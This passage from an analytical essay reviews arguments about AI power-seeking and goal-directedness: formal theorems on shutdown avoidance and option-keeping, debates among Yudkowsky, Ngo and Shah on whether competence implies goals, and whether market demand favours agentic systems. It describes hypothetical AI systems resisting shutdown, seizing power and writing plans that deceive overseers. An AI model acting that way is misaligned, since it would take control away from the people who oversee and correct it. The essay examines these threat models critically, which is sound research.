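Turner later connected this result to coherence. Relabelling the outcomes in a coherent preference ordering also relabels them in the matching von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, so the same count applies to preferences, and four of the six strict rankings of the three rooms lead the robot to turn right. Where the theorems apply, coherent preferences over states are therefore some evidence that an agent will stay alive and keep its options open. This qualifies the claim that coherence implies nothing about behaviour.

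The result disappears if preferences range over whole histories. Suppose the robot has two buttons, *a* and *b*. In the corridor, *a* takes it left and *b* takes it right. On the landing, *a* opens R1 and *b* opens R2. In L the buttons do nothing, but the robot can still press them. After two presses there are four possible histories: *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. The robot can prefer *aa* to *ab*, even though both leave it in L. In 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these histories, the best one goes left, so neither direction is favoured. The same is true with more presses, because half of the histories always begin with *a*.

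Turner concludes that an agent with arbitrary preferences over histories has no tendency to keep its options open, and that we can infer nothing about its behavior from its coherence. Shah's twitching robot is an agent of this kind. So the theorems require the same assumption as the coherence arguments, that the agent has preferences over outcomes.

### From useful to catastrophic

Even for an agent that cares about outcomes, it is a long way from "power is useful" to "the agent will take over the world". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

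- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

In stating the thesis, Bostrom asserts goal realisation and infers goal pursuit from it. Thorstad rejects the inference because agents have more than one goal. Like Carlsmith's employee who considers stealing from her company, he has many uses for money, but his scruples would keep him from robbing a bank even if he could get away with it. The step to catastrophic goal pursuit fails for a similar reason. Most of us want to be paid, but few of us would steal on a large scale, and hardly anyone wants to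 rule the world, even with a guarantee of success. So anyone arguing for the risk has to show both that an AI would want power and that it would care very little about what people lose.

A misaligned AI might still share our scruples, since even an AI that values our drinking green tea slightly too highly is misaligned. Thorstad says the argument needs a much more serious fault. The AI must give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that achievable progress towards it would outweigh everything else. He thinks the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal fall well short of this, and that many of them depend on very simple systems.

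Thorstad also presented GPT-4o, a language model that was no longer among the best, with a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs as fast as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which suggests that it understood what its user would want. The refusal is weaker evidence about how a system with the power to carry out the plan would behave because, as Thorstad notes, a system that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by telling us.

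### A comfortable place to sleep

Thorstad has three objections to the theorem itself. One is that it supports the wrong premise. In the risk case, resistance to shutdown explains why we couldn't switch off an AI that was already trying to take over. The case still has to show that the AI would try to take over. Showing that it would seek power in the formal sense doesn't establish this, because formal power is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to seek that too.

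His second objection replaces the off state with a place he calls Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. It can move from any of these states to any other, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so entering it can't lose the vote. In the robot's case, we could turn L into a dormitory with three beds:

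| What we count as an outcome | On the left | On the right | Share of rankings that favour right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final room | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The history of two button presses | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| The final room, or the bed if the robot is in the dormitory | 3 | 2 | 2/5 |

Thorstad argues that a defender of the theorem has two options, and both cause problems. The defender could say that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we could make AI safe by building one. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the beds are much the same, but then we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer much evidence that the agent would avoid it. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer. The defender could add that the world contains more differences worth caring about than a dormitory does. That is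 plausible, but it depends on which differences will matter to the AI, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 rearrangements of these values rank a crime highest. It doesn't follow that he is lucky to be law-abiding, or that he would become more dangerous if he thought of further crimes. His upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others. He expects the same of a superintelligent system with a reasonable, if imperfect, education.

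This objection shows that we can't infer a probability directly from the count. However, Thorstad's comparison assumes that training will give an AI decent values about as reliably as upbringing gives them to people, or at least reliably enough to avoid the worst values. Many people who worry about AI deny this. The theorem can't settle whether they are right, since it doesn't model learning.

### Goals that training leaves open

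Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to bring training into the model. They accept that training doesn't pick a goal at random from all possible goals, so they consider only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call this the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with its training, and they lead to different behaviour only when somebody moves the coin.

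Suppose the agent meets a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so we can rearrange those rewards and the goal will still be compatible with training. If the agent would shut down under one assignment of rewards, we can swap the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to, and it will then prefer to carry on. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* different goals that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour carrying on. That is two thirds when there are two such states, as in the robot's corridor, and 90% when there are nine.

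The swap works only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose it could shut down in one step, or walk for five more steps to a room where it can stay forever. If γ is 0.9, a reward in that room is worth about 5.9 times as much as the same reward in the off state, which the agent collects only once. If γ is 0.5, the reward in the room is worth only about 0.06 times as much, and the argument fails for that room.

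Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and hope that later work will relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, chosen at random from the goals compatible with that training. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor γ, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training.

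The result depends heavily on two of these assumptions. The first is that rewards can't be negative, which means that continuing to operate never makes the agent worse off. This excludes agents that find continued operation a burden. The second is that the goal is chosen at random, and Thorstad's objection applies again here. People and machines usually extend what they have learned to new cases by similarity, so the goals that fit the training are not all equally likely. Still, the result shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with a very large number of goals, a point that Thorstad's comparison with upbringing leaves out. A defender of AI's good character therefore needs some reason to expect training to favour the harmless ones.

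An older model, from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), deals with resources directly. It divides the world into regions and has an agent decide how to distribute resources among them, with rules for how each region changes and how resources produce more resources. An agent that cares about only one region has a reason to take resources from the others, even if they are inhabited, provided it gains more than it uses. Taking resources is closer to the harm people fear than avoiding shutdown is. But the agent's indifference to the other regions is an assumption of the example, and Thorstad asked why we should expect an AI to be indifferent to us.

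### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes that she has desires and that we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some reply that a superintelligence could get rich with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's drawbacks would be minor is already assuming something about her desires.

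In a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, however much money or safety each would bring her. With more options, every act still has a real chance of being the best, at least 25% with three acts and at least 12.5% with four. This holds when Sia may care about which act she performs as well as about its consequences. Gallow thinks we should allow for that, because an AI that loves calculating the digits of π may not want to stop calculating in order to conquer anyone.

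He does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because averaging over many possible results tends to give a middling value, while a nearly certain result can be very good or very bad. She is also biased, at least in many simple cases, towards keeping her present desires. Suppose changing them would make her choose A over B later. If she now prefers B, she has a reason not to change them, and if she now prefers A, the change makes no difference.

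Finally, Sia is biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Nine of her ten plans begin by waiting, so if she picks the best plan and sticks to it, she will probably wait on the first day. Similarly, the robot in the corridor will probably go right, because each of the three rooms is equally likely to be its favourite and two of them are on the right.

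None of these is a bias towards survival, resources or technology. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. If she is a very disruptive agent, staying alive may leave more to chance than dying. Thorstad cites Gallow's further point that getting rid of humans might also close off options, because Sia would have fewer agents to deal with. Gallow concludes that the biases may give us some reason to worry about superintelligence but don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

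### How much power is at stake

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for what is right in the thesis after reading Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad. He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. His agents move through a decision tree and maximise expected utility over its final outcomes, although he is sceptical of the arguments that advanced systems must do so. Their utility functions can come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no possible utility function, and gives probability zero to being indifferent between all outcomes.

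In this setting, an agent's power depends on the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever it wants, it chooses that position with probability 1. It will also accept some loss or risk to get there.

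Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates the usual list of convergent goals. A dead agent can't affect anything, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options. Free information never removes an option either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But he admits that these comparisons are idealised. The idealisation also explains why Gallow found no bias towards survival. If Sia can care about the difference between being dead and sitting still, then death gives her an outcome she can't get by staying alive.

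Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the amount of power often can't tell us which way an agent will go. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving an even chance of each of the other two. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. Its expected utility depends on what it is like:

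| The agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: utilities 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: utilities 1, 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Tarsney proves by example that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection from the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which position a random agent would choose unless we know how common the two types are.

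He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So the thesis predicts much more about an AI that has a good chance of gaining control of almost everything, unless it expects to do very well without seeking that control or would lose a lot by trying. If advanced AI systems live among many rivals, as powerful people do today, seeking power will usually be risky and will rule out other good things, such as a quiet life. The thesis may then predict little about them.

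The exception covers the cases that worry people most, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough cause for worry. However, he doesn't claim that the chance is 50%. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he leaves open whether those systems will be averse to seeking power.

Power over outcomes also needn't come at anyone's expense. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes scarce only when agents want different things and won't give way.

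### Premises the theorems leave out

Someone who wants to argue from these theorems to a catastrophe has to defend at least the following premises on other grounds:

1. The system pursues a goal, well enough that it would act differently if it had a different goal.
2. It has the other properties that the risk case needs, including long-term goals about the world and, whatever else it cares about, a preference for seizing power over its best alternative.
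3. Many of the differences that matter to it can arise only if it keeps running.
4. Design and training don't reliably favour goals under which the system would accept shutdown and leave people in control.
5. The power it seeks is power that people would have to lose.
6. People can't stop the system in time, and their loss of control is both permanent and catastrophic. The theorems give some help with this premise, since an agent that avoids shutdown is harder to stop.

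## Does competence at difficult tasks show that a system is goal-directed?

The theorems about power-seeking assume that a system pursues a goal. People who expect advanced AI to pursue goals often point to the work we want from it. They argue that very few courses of action would cure a disease or build a successful company, so a system that can do such things must be choosing its actions based on their results.

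Yudkowsky defended versions of this argument in two online conversations in 2021. In September, he and Ngo discussed whether people could build AI that understands the world much better than we do but is less inclined to pursue goals in it. He continued the dispute with Shah in November. Yudkowsky was answering particular questions, and he asked readers not to call any of his answers his main argument. He uses "consequentialism" to mean selecting actions by their results, not the moral theory.

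### When few actions work

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with ten options at each, and a billion of the 10²⁰ possible sequences succeed. A system that picks its steps at random will succeed about once in a hundred billion attempts. If a system succeeds regularly, something must have fitted its actions to the result.

A system can be competent at a difficult task without doing any search itself. A lookup table for noughts and crosses can play well because a program that did search supplied its moves. Yudkowsky gives the similar example of a cat, which catches mice in all sorts of places, although we might not find a part of its brain that searches for ways to do so. Evolution shaped the brain, and each failure to catch a mouse may adjust many small parts of it.

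The argument is about unfamiliar problems because stored responses work only in situations similar to earlier ones. Yudkowsky compares an agent with a goal to a book of regulations. Even a simple goal can require very complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. An agent that models the world can work out what to do from the goal, while the book would need an unmanageable number of rules to do as well.

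The argument then runs as follows:

1. Only rare sequences of actions will solve a hard, unfamiliar problem.
2. A system that reliably solves such problems can't have stored the answers, so it must select actions by their likely results.
3. The skill of selecting actions by their results is general, so a system that has it for the tasks we want can also use it for tasks we fear.
4. Therefore, a system that is competent enough to be very useful will, by default, also be capable of steering the world towards outcomes we don't want.

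Yudkowsky illustrates step 3 with cars. If we train a system to drive red cars, it will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have almost everything in common. Similarly, natural selection favored ancestors who were good at things like chipping stone handaxes and outwitting each other, and the brains that resulted could also build nuclear power plants. He expects training to find general skills because a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and a search will usually find patterns that help with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.

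Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, restated the argument in what may be its strongest form, which makes no assumptions about minds. His example is a written plan that makes almost anyone who follows it rich by starting a company. Markets and competitors differ, so the plan must include ways to notice obstacles and get around them. Following it will push events towards wealth no matter who wrote it, even if an AI, alone or with a person, revises it along the way. Soares adds that we can't infer which outcome a plan aims at from the fact that it works.

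Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was trusting a single abstraction, consequentialism, too much. In an exchange quoted at the start of the Shah and Yudkowsky conversation, he asked what predictions it had made in advance, to help him judge whether it was a well-defined concept or a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that consequentialism is more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity, and that the right question is how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction. This is a fair answer, but it means we need evidence about real systems as well as the argument.

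Yudkowsky also limits his claim to the systems people are likely to build first, so a counterexample has to be a system people might actually build. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI that solves difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. He thinks someone with enough knowledge could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

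### Systems that are good at one thing

Ngo's first example was an AI trained to prove mathematical theorems, which he thought could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematicians do pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he conceded that a program might combine memorised patterns with a separate search procedure, as AlphaZero does for board games, and prove theorems at a superhuman level without being an agent in any worrying sense.

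Competence at a difficult task isn't enough to show that a system is goal-directed, because the kind of task also matters. Yudkowsky thinks science is more dangerous than formal mathematics because a scientist has to model the real world and design experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between her hypotheses. He granted that an AI that only analysed other people's data, such as the records of a particle collider, would lack an important part of this. Ngo thinks that such abilities come in degrees, and that training data could determine how much of them a system acquires.

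Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what we can learn from humans. Ngo pointed out that evolution did much more to make our brains good at gaining power than at science. He inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can be separated. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make us mistake different skills for a single one. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that if we knew nothing about eyes and ears, we would be more inclined to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. So our ignorance doesn't clearly favour either side.

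A harder case is an AI that designs molecular machines but is bad at understanding or manipulating people. It might design them the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general ability to learn. Yudkowsky replied, "Perhaps, but not by default". A commenter suggested giving such a system little information beyond physics and chemistry and testing its designs in isolation.

Shah proposed some narrower tools for AI safety research. One would give readable names to the parts of a neural network, another would rewrite the network as code that people can follow, and a third would search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. In his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky objected that these tools wouldn't help enough to prevent a catastrophe, not that they would have goals. He suspects that optimists imagine a powerful system when asked how useful it would be and a weak one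 when asked how safe it would be. That may be true of some people, but how much help we need is a separate question from whether competence requires goals.

Ngo also imagined an agent that is competent only for short periods. We might train it on experiments lasting hours or days, and it might reason very well over those periods but forget what it was doing if we ran it for a month. Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would hold. He mentioned a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled passages of about 4,000.

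METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Ngo's imagined agent could also complete tasks of this length. METR's estimate therefore shows considerable competence, but we can't infer from it whether the system could keep to a goal for months, or would want to.

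### Systems that only write plans

Ngo's other case is a planner that can work on any subject. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it writes a plan that would achieve the goal. Similarly, a satnav searches for the best route to whatever destination we enter, but it doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to stop us from switching it off. Ngo concludes that a system can reason about how to achieve a goal without using that reasoning to choose its own actions.

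In the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky accepted that this planner is a coherent idea and might be somewhat safer, but he gave several reasons to expect little safety from it:

- Someone could give the planner a description of the actual world and connect its output to machines that carry out the plan. He thought this might take only one more line of code.
- Training a system to plan for imaginary situations might produce one that cares about something else, as selection for reproductive success did with humans.
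- A plan is useful only if we couldn't easily have found it ourselves. A program that prints a message telling Ngo to save the world is perfectly safe, but the message doesn't help him. A plan that did help would require the system to understand a great many complicated things, and a mistake in where it was aiming could be very dangerous.

The first reason shows how easily someone could turn a planner into an agent. The combined system would be goal-directed, but its goal would be the one that person entered. This matters a great deal if we are worried about careless or malicious users, but it doesn't show that the planner had a goal before someone made it part of an agent, just as a satnav doesn't have the goal of reaching Cardiff before someone installs it in a self-driving car.

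The second reason is a claim about training, and we can't tell from a planner's competence whether it is true. The third makes it harder to check a plan before following it. Shah agreed that people might miss the danger in a sufficiently complicated plan. But he thought limiting an AI to writing plans would raise the level of intelligence it needed to cause a catastrophe, perhaps by enough to matter.

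Shah was at first unsure what Yudkowsky meant by saying that the plan itself is dangerous. He took it to mean that any plan powerful enough to build advanced nanotechnology is dangerous, whoever wrote it, which seemed obviously false if the writer had good motives. To test this, he asked whether an enhanced version of himself or Yudkowsky could write a plan to help an alien civilisation improve its world while still accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares replied that he could help the aliens but would not be motivated to. Yudkowsky likewise said that he could help fictional baby-eating aliens on their own terms if somebody paid him enough, but he wouldn't want to.

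Shah then took the claim to be that reading a planner's plan won't protect us if the planner has bad goals, because it will choose a plan that convinces us and still serves those goals. So Shah and Yudkowsky both distinguished the ability to find a plan from the motivation to carry it out. Soares added that if someone had a powerful system that only produced plans for a given goal, and those plans left room for correction, most of the problem would be solved. In his view, the hard part is getting a powerful system to aim at what we choose. Competence is evidence that a system can find plans, but the danger Soares describes depends on what the system is aiming at.

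### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model consists of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. It receives a goal as an input. A goal might be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

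The competence premise is that for every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent does at least 80% as well as a perfect one. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one given state to another. Then we can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, and its error is limited:

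|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The procedure is to offer the agent bets and see which it takes. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 80% of pushes. To find out what the robot has learned about the door, we give it this goal: either press the green button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or press the red button and then have it open more than *k* times. We only need to see which button it presses first, and we repeat the test for different values of *k*.

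A perfect agent presses red when *k* is 15, because the door has a 63% chance of opening more than 15 times. When *k* is 16, it presses green, because the chance of at most 16 openings is 59%. It switches at 16 out of 20, so our estimate is 0.8. A less competent agent might switch a little early or late. Each push counts as two subgoals (pushing the door and seeing what happens) and the button counts as one, so *n* is 41. If δ is 0.2, the formula limits the error to 0.1. With 2,000 pushes, the limit falls to 0.01. We can repeat this for every state and action to get the whole model.

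The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that only has to achieve single-step goals needn't have learned such a model.

The theorem doesn't show how the agent works inside. A huge lookup table with an entry for every goal and history would satisfy the premise, and we could extract the same probabilities from it. The theorem also applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent. If an AI can achieve any goal inside a chemistry laboratory, it must have a good model of the laboratory, but the theorem doesn't imply that it has a good model of the people outside. So the theorem doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's example of a system that designs molecular machines but knows little about us. For an agent that is competent across the whole human world, though, the theorem supports one of Carlsmith's conditions, that the system understands the world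 well enough to recognise routes to power.

The theorem yields a model of the environment but doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies all the goals. If we know the environment and the goal, we can calculate a good policy. If we know the environment and the policy, we can try to infer the goal, though Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the policy does little to determine the goal without further assumptions. Richens and colleagues infer the environment from the policy and the goals. We can therefore learn from the robot's policy how often the door opens, even if the robot would stand still forever without instructions.

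### Assigned goals and lasting goals

Much the same is true of a system that carries out its own plans. Suppose an assistant fixes a payroll program on Monday and books a conference on Tuesday. While it works on the program, we can predict its behaviour well by asking what would best fix the program, so it is goal-directed during that task. But that question won't help us predict what it does on Tuesday. There may be no single outcome that it pursues on both days.

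| System | Searches for plans | Carries them out | Keeps a goal across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satnav | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant that pursues whatever task it gets | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI that does its tasks in order to gain power later | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An assigned goal can still be dangerous. If a user asks the assistant to make as much money as possible over ten years, that goal has a long horizon and a wide scope. The theorems about power-seeking may then apply, with the user's goal in place of the system's own. But the danger depends on what people ask for and how the assistant interprets it, as well as on the assistant's competence.

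Yudkowsky suspected that goals might also appear inside a system that nobody asked to pursue any. In his conversation with Shah, he considered a language model that predicts scientific writing as well as a scientist could write it. A scientist who wants to explain some data forms hypotheses, notices where they fail and adjusts them, and may have to invent a tool like calculus. Yudkowsky asked whether the model would contain a small goal-oriented mind that did the same. Shah suggested that it might instead contain beliefs about the world, including beliefs about which actions would best achieve which goals, and ways of deriving new beliefs. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had worked out how a system could make such predictions without any goal-oriented process inside.

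Even if he is right, the goal of that process could be only to predict the next passage well, which is much narrower than a lasting goal about the world. He also raised a worse possibility, that training might find a small superintelligence with long-term goals, which predicts well because it realises that this will help it achieve them. But we couldn't identify this system by its accuracy, because a model that only made predictions could be just as accurate.

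The same difficulty arises for the last two systems in the table. If both complete their tasks equally often, we can't tell from their success which one we have, just as we can't tell the minimax player from the lookup table by watching ordinary games. Success on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence that a system isn't acting at random or relying only on memorised answers, and it shows that the system could pursue a lasting goal if it had one. To find out whether it has one, we need other evidence, such as how people trained it or what it does when its assignment ends.

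## Do commercial demand and training for results give reason to expect goal-directed systems?

A system's competence doesn't show whether it keeps a goal across tasks, but we can also consider why people build AI systems and how they train them. Customers pay for results, and developers train many systems by rewarding results. Shah rejected the argument from coherence but took this one much more seriously. In January 2019 he assessed five reasons to think people will build goal-directed AI, and concluded that there were good reasons to expect it by default.

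### Five reasons to build one

The most obvious reason to expect goal-directed systems is that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them. Shah replied that this shows only that a person and an AI together will pursue a goal. For example, a person might decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI might plan only how to get it done by evening. He didn't claim this would be safe, since a very powerful system could do a lot of damage in a day. He also acknowledged that his reply gets weaker as AI improves. If an AI is much more intelligent than its owner, the owner will probably do best to leave most decisions to it, and the AI could then look mostly goal-directed.

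People also want AI to find solutions they would never have thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against a champion. A program that searches for ways to win can find such a move, which a program that only copied human players would be unlikely to do. Shah thought this was a good argument for expecting goal-directed systems, but he hoped that other methods could also find such solutions. For example, a system might reason as people do but for much longer than any person could, or it might remain uncertain about its goal and ask whenever the possible goals called for very different actions.

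Another reason was the progress of reinforcement learning, which Shah considered the most likely route to AI that outperforms people. In theory, an agent trained this way maximises its total reward for the rest of time, but the agents of 2019 mostly repeated what had worked in training and did badly in unfamiliar situations. They also learned in episodes, separate runs that each ended, so Shah expected their goals to extend no further than the current episode. To train an AI chief executive this way, a developer would have to let the system run companies repeatedly, for years at a time. Shah concluded that an AI capable of that job would probably come from some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

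Part of this is out of date. Developers now start with a language model trained on a large amount of text, then use reinforcement learning on large numbers of much shorter tasks. The resulting systems can handle many tasks that were not in their training. But each training task still ends, so Shah's point about episodes remains relevant.

Some people expect intelligent AI systems to be goal-directed because the intelligent creatures we already know seem quite goal-directed. Shah considered this very weak evidence, because humans are a sample of one. We could add octopuses and other clever animals, but evolution produced all of them through a fairly blind search. The comparison made him more wary of evolving AI systems this way, but not much more confident that every good AI system must be goal-directed.

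The last reason is that a goal makes a system easier to predict. We can't predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but we can predict that he will beat us. Shah found this argument puzzling because, if goal-directed systems tend to cause catastrophes, being able to predict the catastrophe more easily is an odd reason to build one. He also thought that we would usually know much more about a system we had built than just its goal, and could use this knowledge to predict it better.

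The arguments about serving people's goals and outperforming people are the strongest, but they give us more reason to expect assigned goals than lasting ones. People want an assistant to stop working on Monday's payroll program when they need it to book Tuesday's conference. In the discussion below his post, Shah described an AI that helps him with one project, then switches to another when he does. He thought this AI was directed at whatever goal he had, not at either project. If it is uncertain about what he wants, it needn't have the usual incentive to survive, because it can learn something about what he wants from his attempt to switch it off.

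When asked whether an AI that imitated a person would be as goal-directed as that person, Shah said he expected it to be less inclined to seek resources. It would acquire anything it had seen the person acquire, but if it came across a new kind of resource, it might first try to find out what the person would do. He admitted that this assumes a better method of imitation than the existing ones. With existing methods, the AI might take the new resource, leave it alone or burn it so that nobody else could have it.

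### Efficiency for free

In a comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah's post on the consequences of his own view, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that competition could push people towards goal-directed systems even if they would rather build something else. A goal-directed system is efficient without extra design work, because it looks for the most effective way to achieve its goal. The designer of an alternative has to make it both efficient and safe, and competitive pressure may turn it into something close to a goal-directed agent anyway. For example, a company whose AI asks for approval before every purchase might lose business to a rival whose AI buys things without asking.

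Dai had earlier suggested other pressures. A group could cooperate by building an agent with a goal that combines its members' values and that each member can check. If this gave the group an economic or military advantage, its rivals might have to do the same. People might also want an AI with fixed goals to protect them from manipulation, or trust an AI with explicit values more than one that a distant stranger controls.

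Shah thought the argument from competition was quite strong, but pointed out that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. Developers might build it anyway because they underestimate the danger or are racing each other, but he hoped that people could convince them of the danger. The alternatives would then have an easier standard to meet. Dai was less hopeful and considered goal-directed systems and the alternatives about equally unpromising.

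Competition favours systems that need less supervision, as in the example of the purchases. It favours systems with lasting goals only if these are more useful than systems that drop each assignment when they finish it. Lasting goals may be more useful in some jobs, such as managing a company for ten years, but Dai's argument doesn't show how many such jobs there are, or whether a series of shorter assignments would do as well.

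### A prediction about people

Shah thinks it matters for safety that these arguments are about economics. If goal-directedness followed mathematically from intelligence, nobody could build a superintelligent system without it, and the only way to make such a system safe would be to give it the right goal. But if we expect goal-directed systems only because people will want to build them, people can look for equally useful designs that aren't goal-directed and try to persuade developers not to build the dangerous kind.

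Shah found it hard to question the assumption that any superintelligent AI would maximise a utility function, because people often relied on it without stating it. Once he gave it up, he found it easier to imagine other systems. One such system would follow instructions with common sense, so it wouldn't stop people from giving it new instructions, even though these would prevent it from carrying out the old ones. He didn't claim to know how to build such a system, but he said we don't know enough to rule it out.

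Commenters also suggested a system that answers questions from its knowledge of the world but never considers what effect its answers will have. It could not set out to deceive anyone, because that requires predicting how they will react. Another suggestion was a model of the world that people could browse like an encyclopedia, looking up what causes a disease or what would probably happen if they started a political movement. Both designs would be more useful the more they knew, but a person would still have to carry out any action, so Dai's argument from competition applies fully to them.

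### Separate services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offered the most detailed alternative, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He thinks people will get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, with no single agent needing all the abilities. *Reframing Superintelligence* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation program could become far better than any human translator without having any use for power. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could keep improving.

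To show how services might handle a long project, Shah imagined one service that spends an hour writing a plan and another that spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever comes after. Each service could be goal-directed for its hour without having goals about what happens afterward.

Drexler argued partly from engineering. People usually build complex products from separate components, and he expected the same of AI. He asked what advantage there could be in training one undifferentiated system to hold conversations, drive cars and do research. He also expected learning to be centralised. If a million self-driving cars send their experience to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can gather experience a million times faster than a single car could. It can then test improved software and install it in every car, so the cars don't have to improve themselves. He concluded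 that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over services, and that competition would provide little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

He accepted that services have risks of their own. People could use them to build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm, and interacting services might unintentionally begin to behave like an agent. He thought it possible, or even likely, that someone would build a highly adaptive agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible.

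### Agents on the market

By 2026 companies were selling agents, so the demand that Shah and Dai predicted exists. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 products that were available to the public at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat assistants that can use tools, five operate a web browser or a whole device, and 13 automate work in businesses.

However, the products don't all show the same degree of goal-directedness. To be in Staufer and colleagues' index, an agent had to be able to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money", through long-term planning. In practice, they counted an agent as meeting this condition if it could work from a general description of a task and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, for instance to open a web page, fill in a form and send it. An agent can do this without having any goal that lasts after the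 form is sent.

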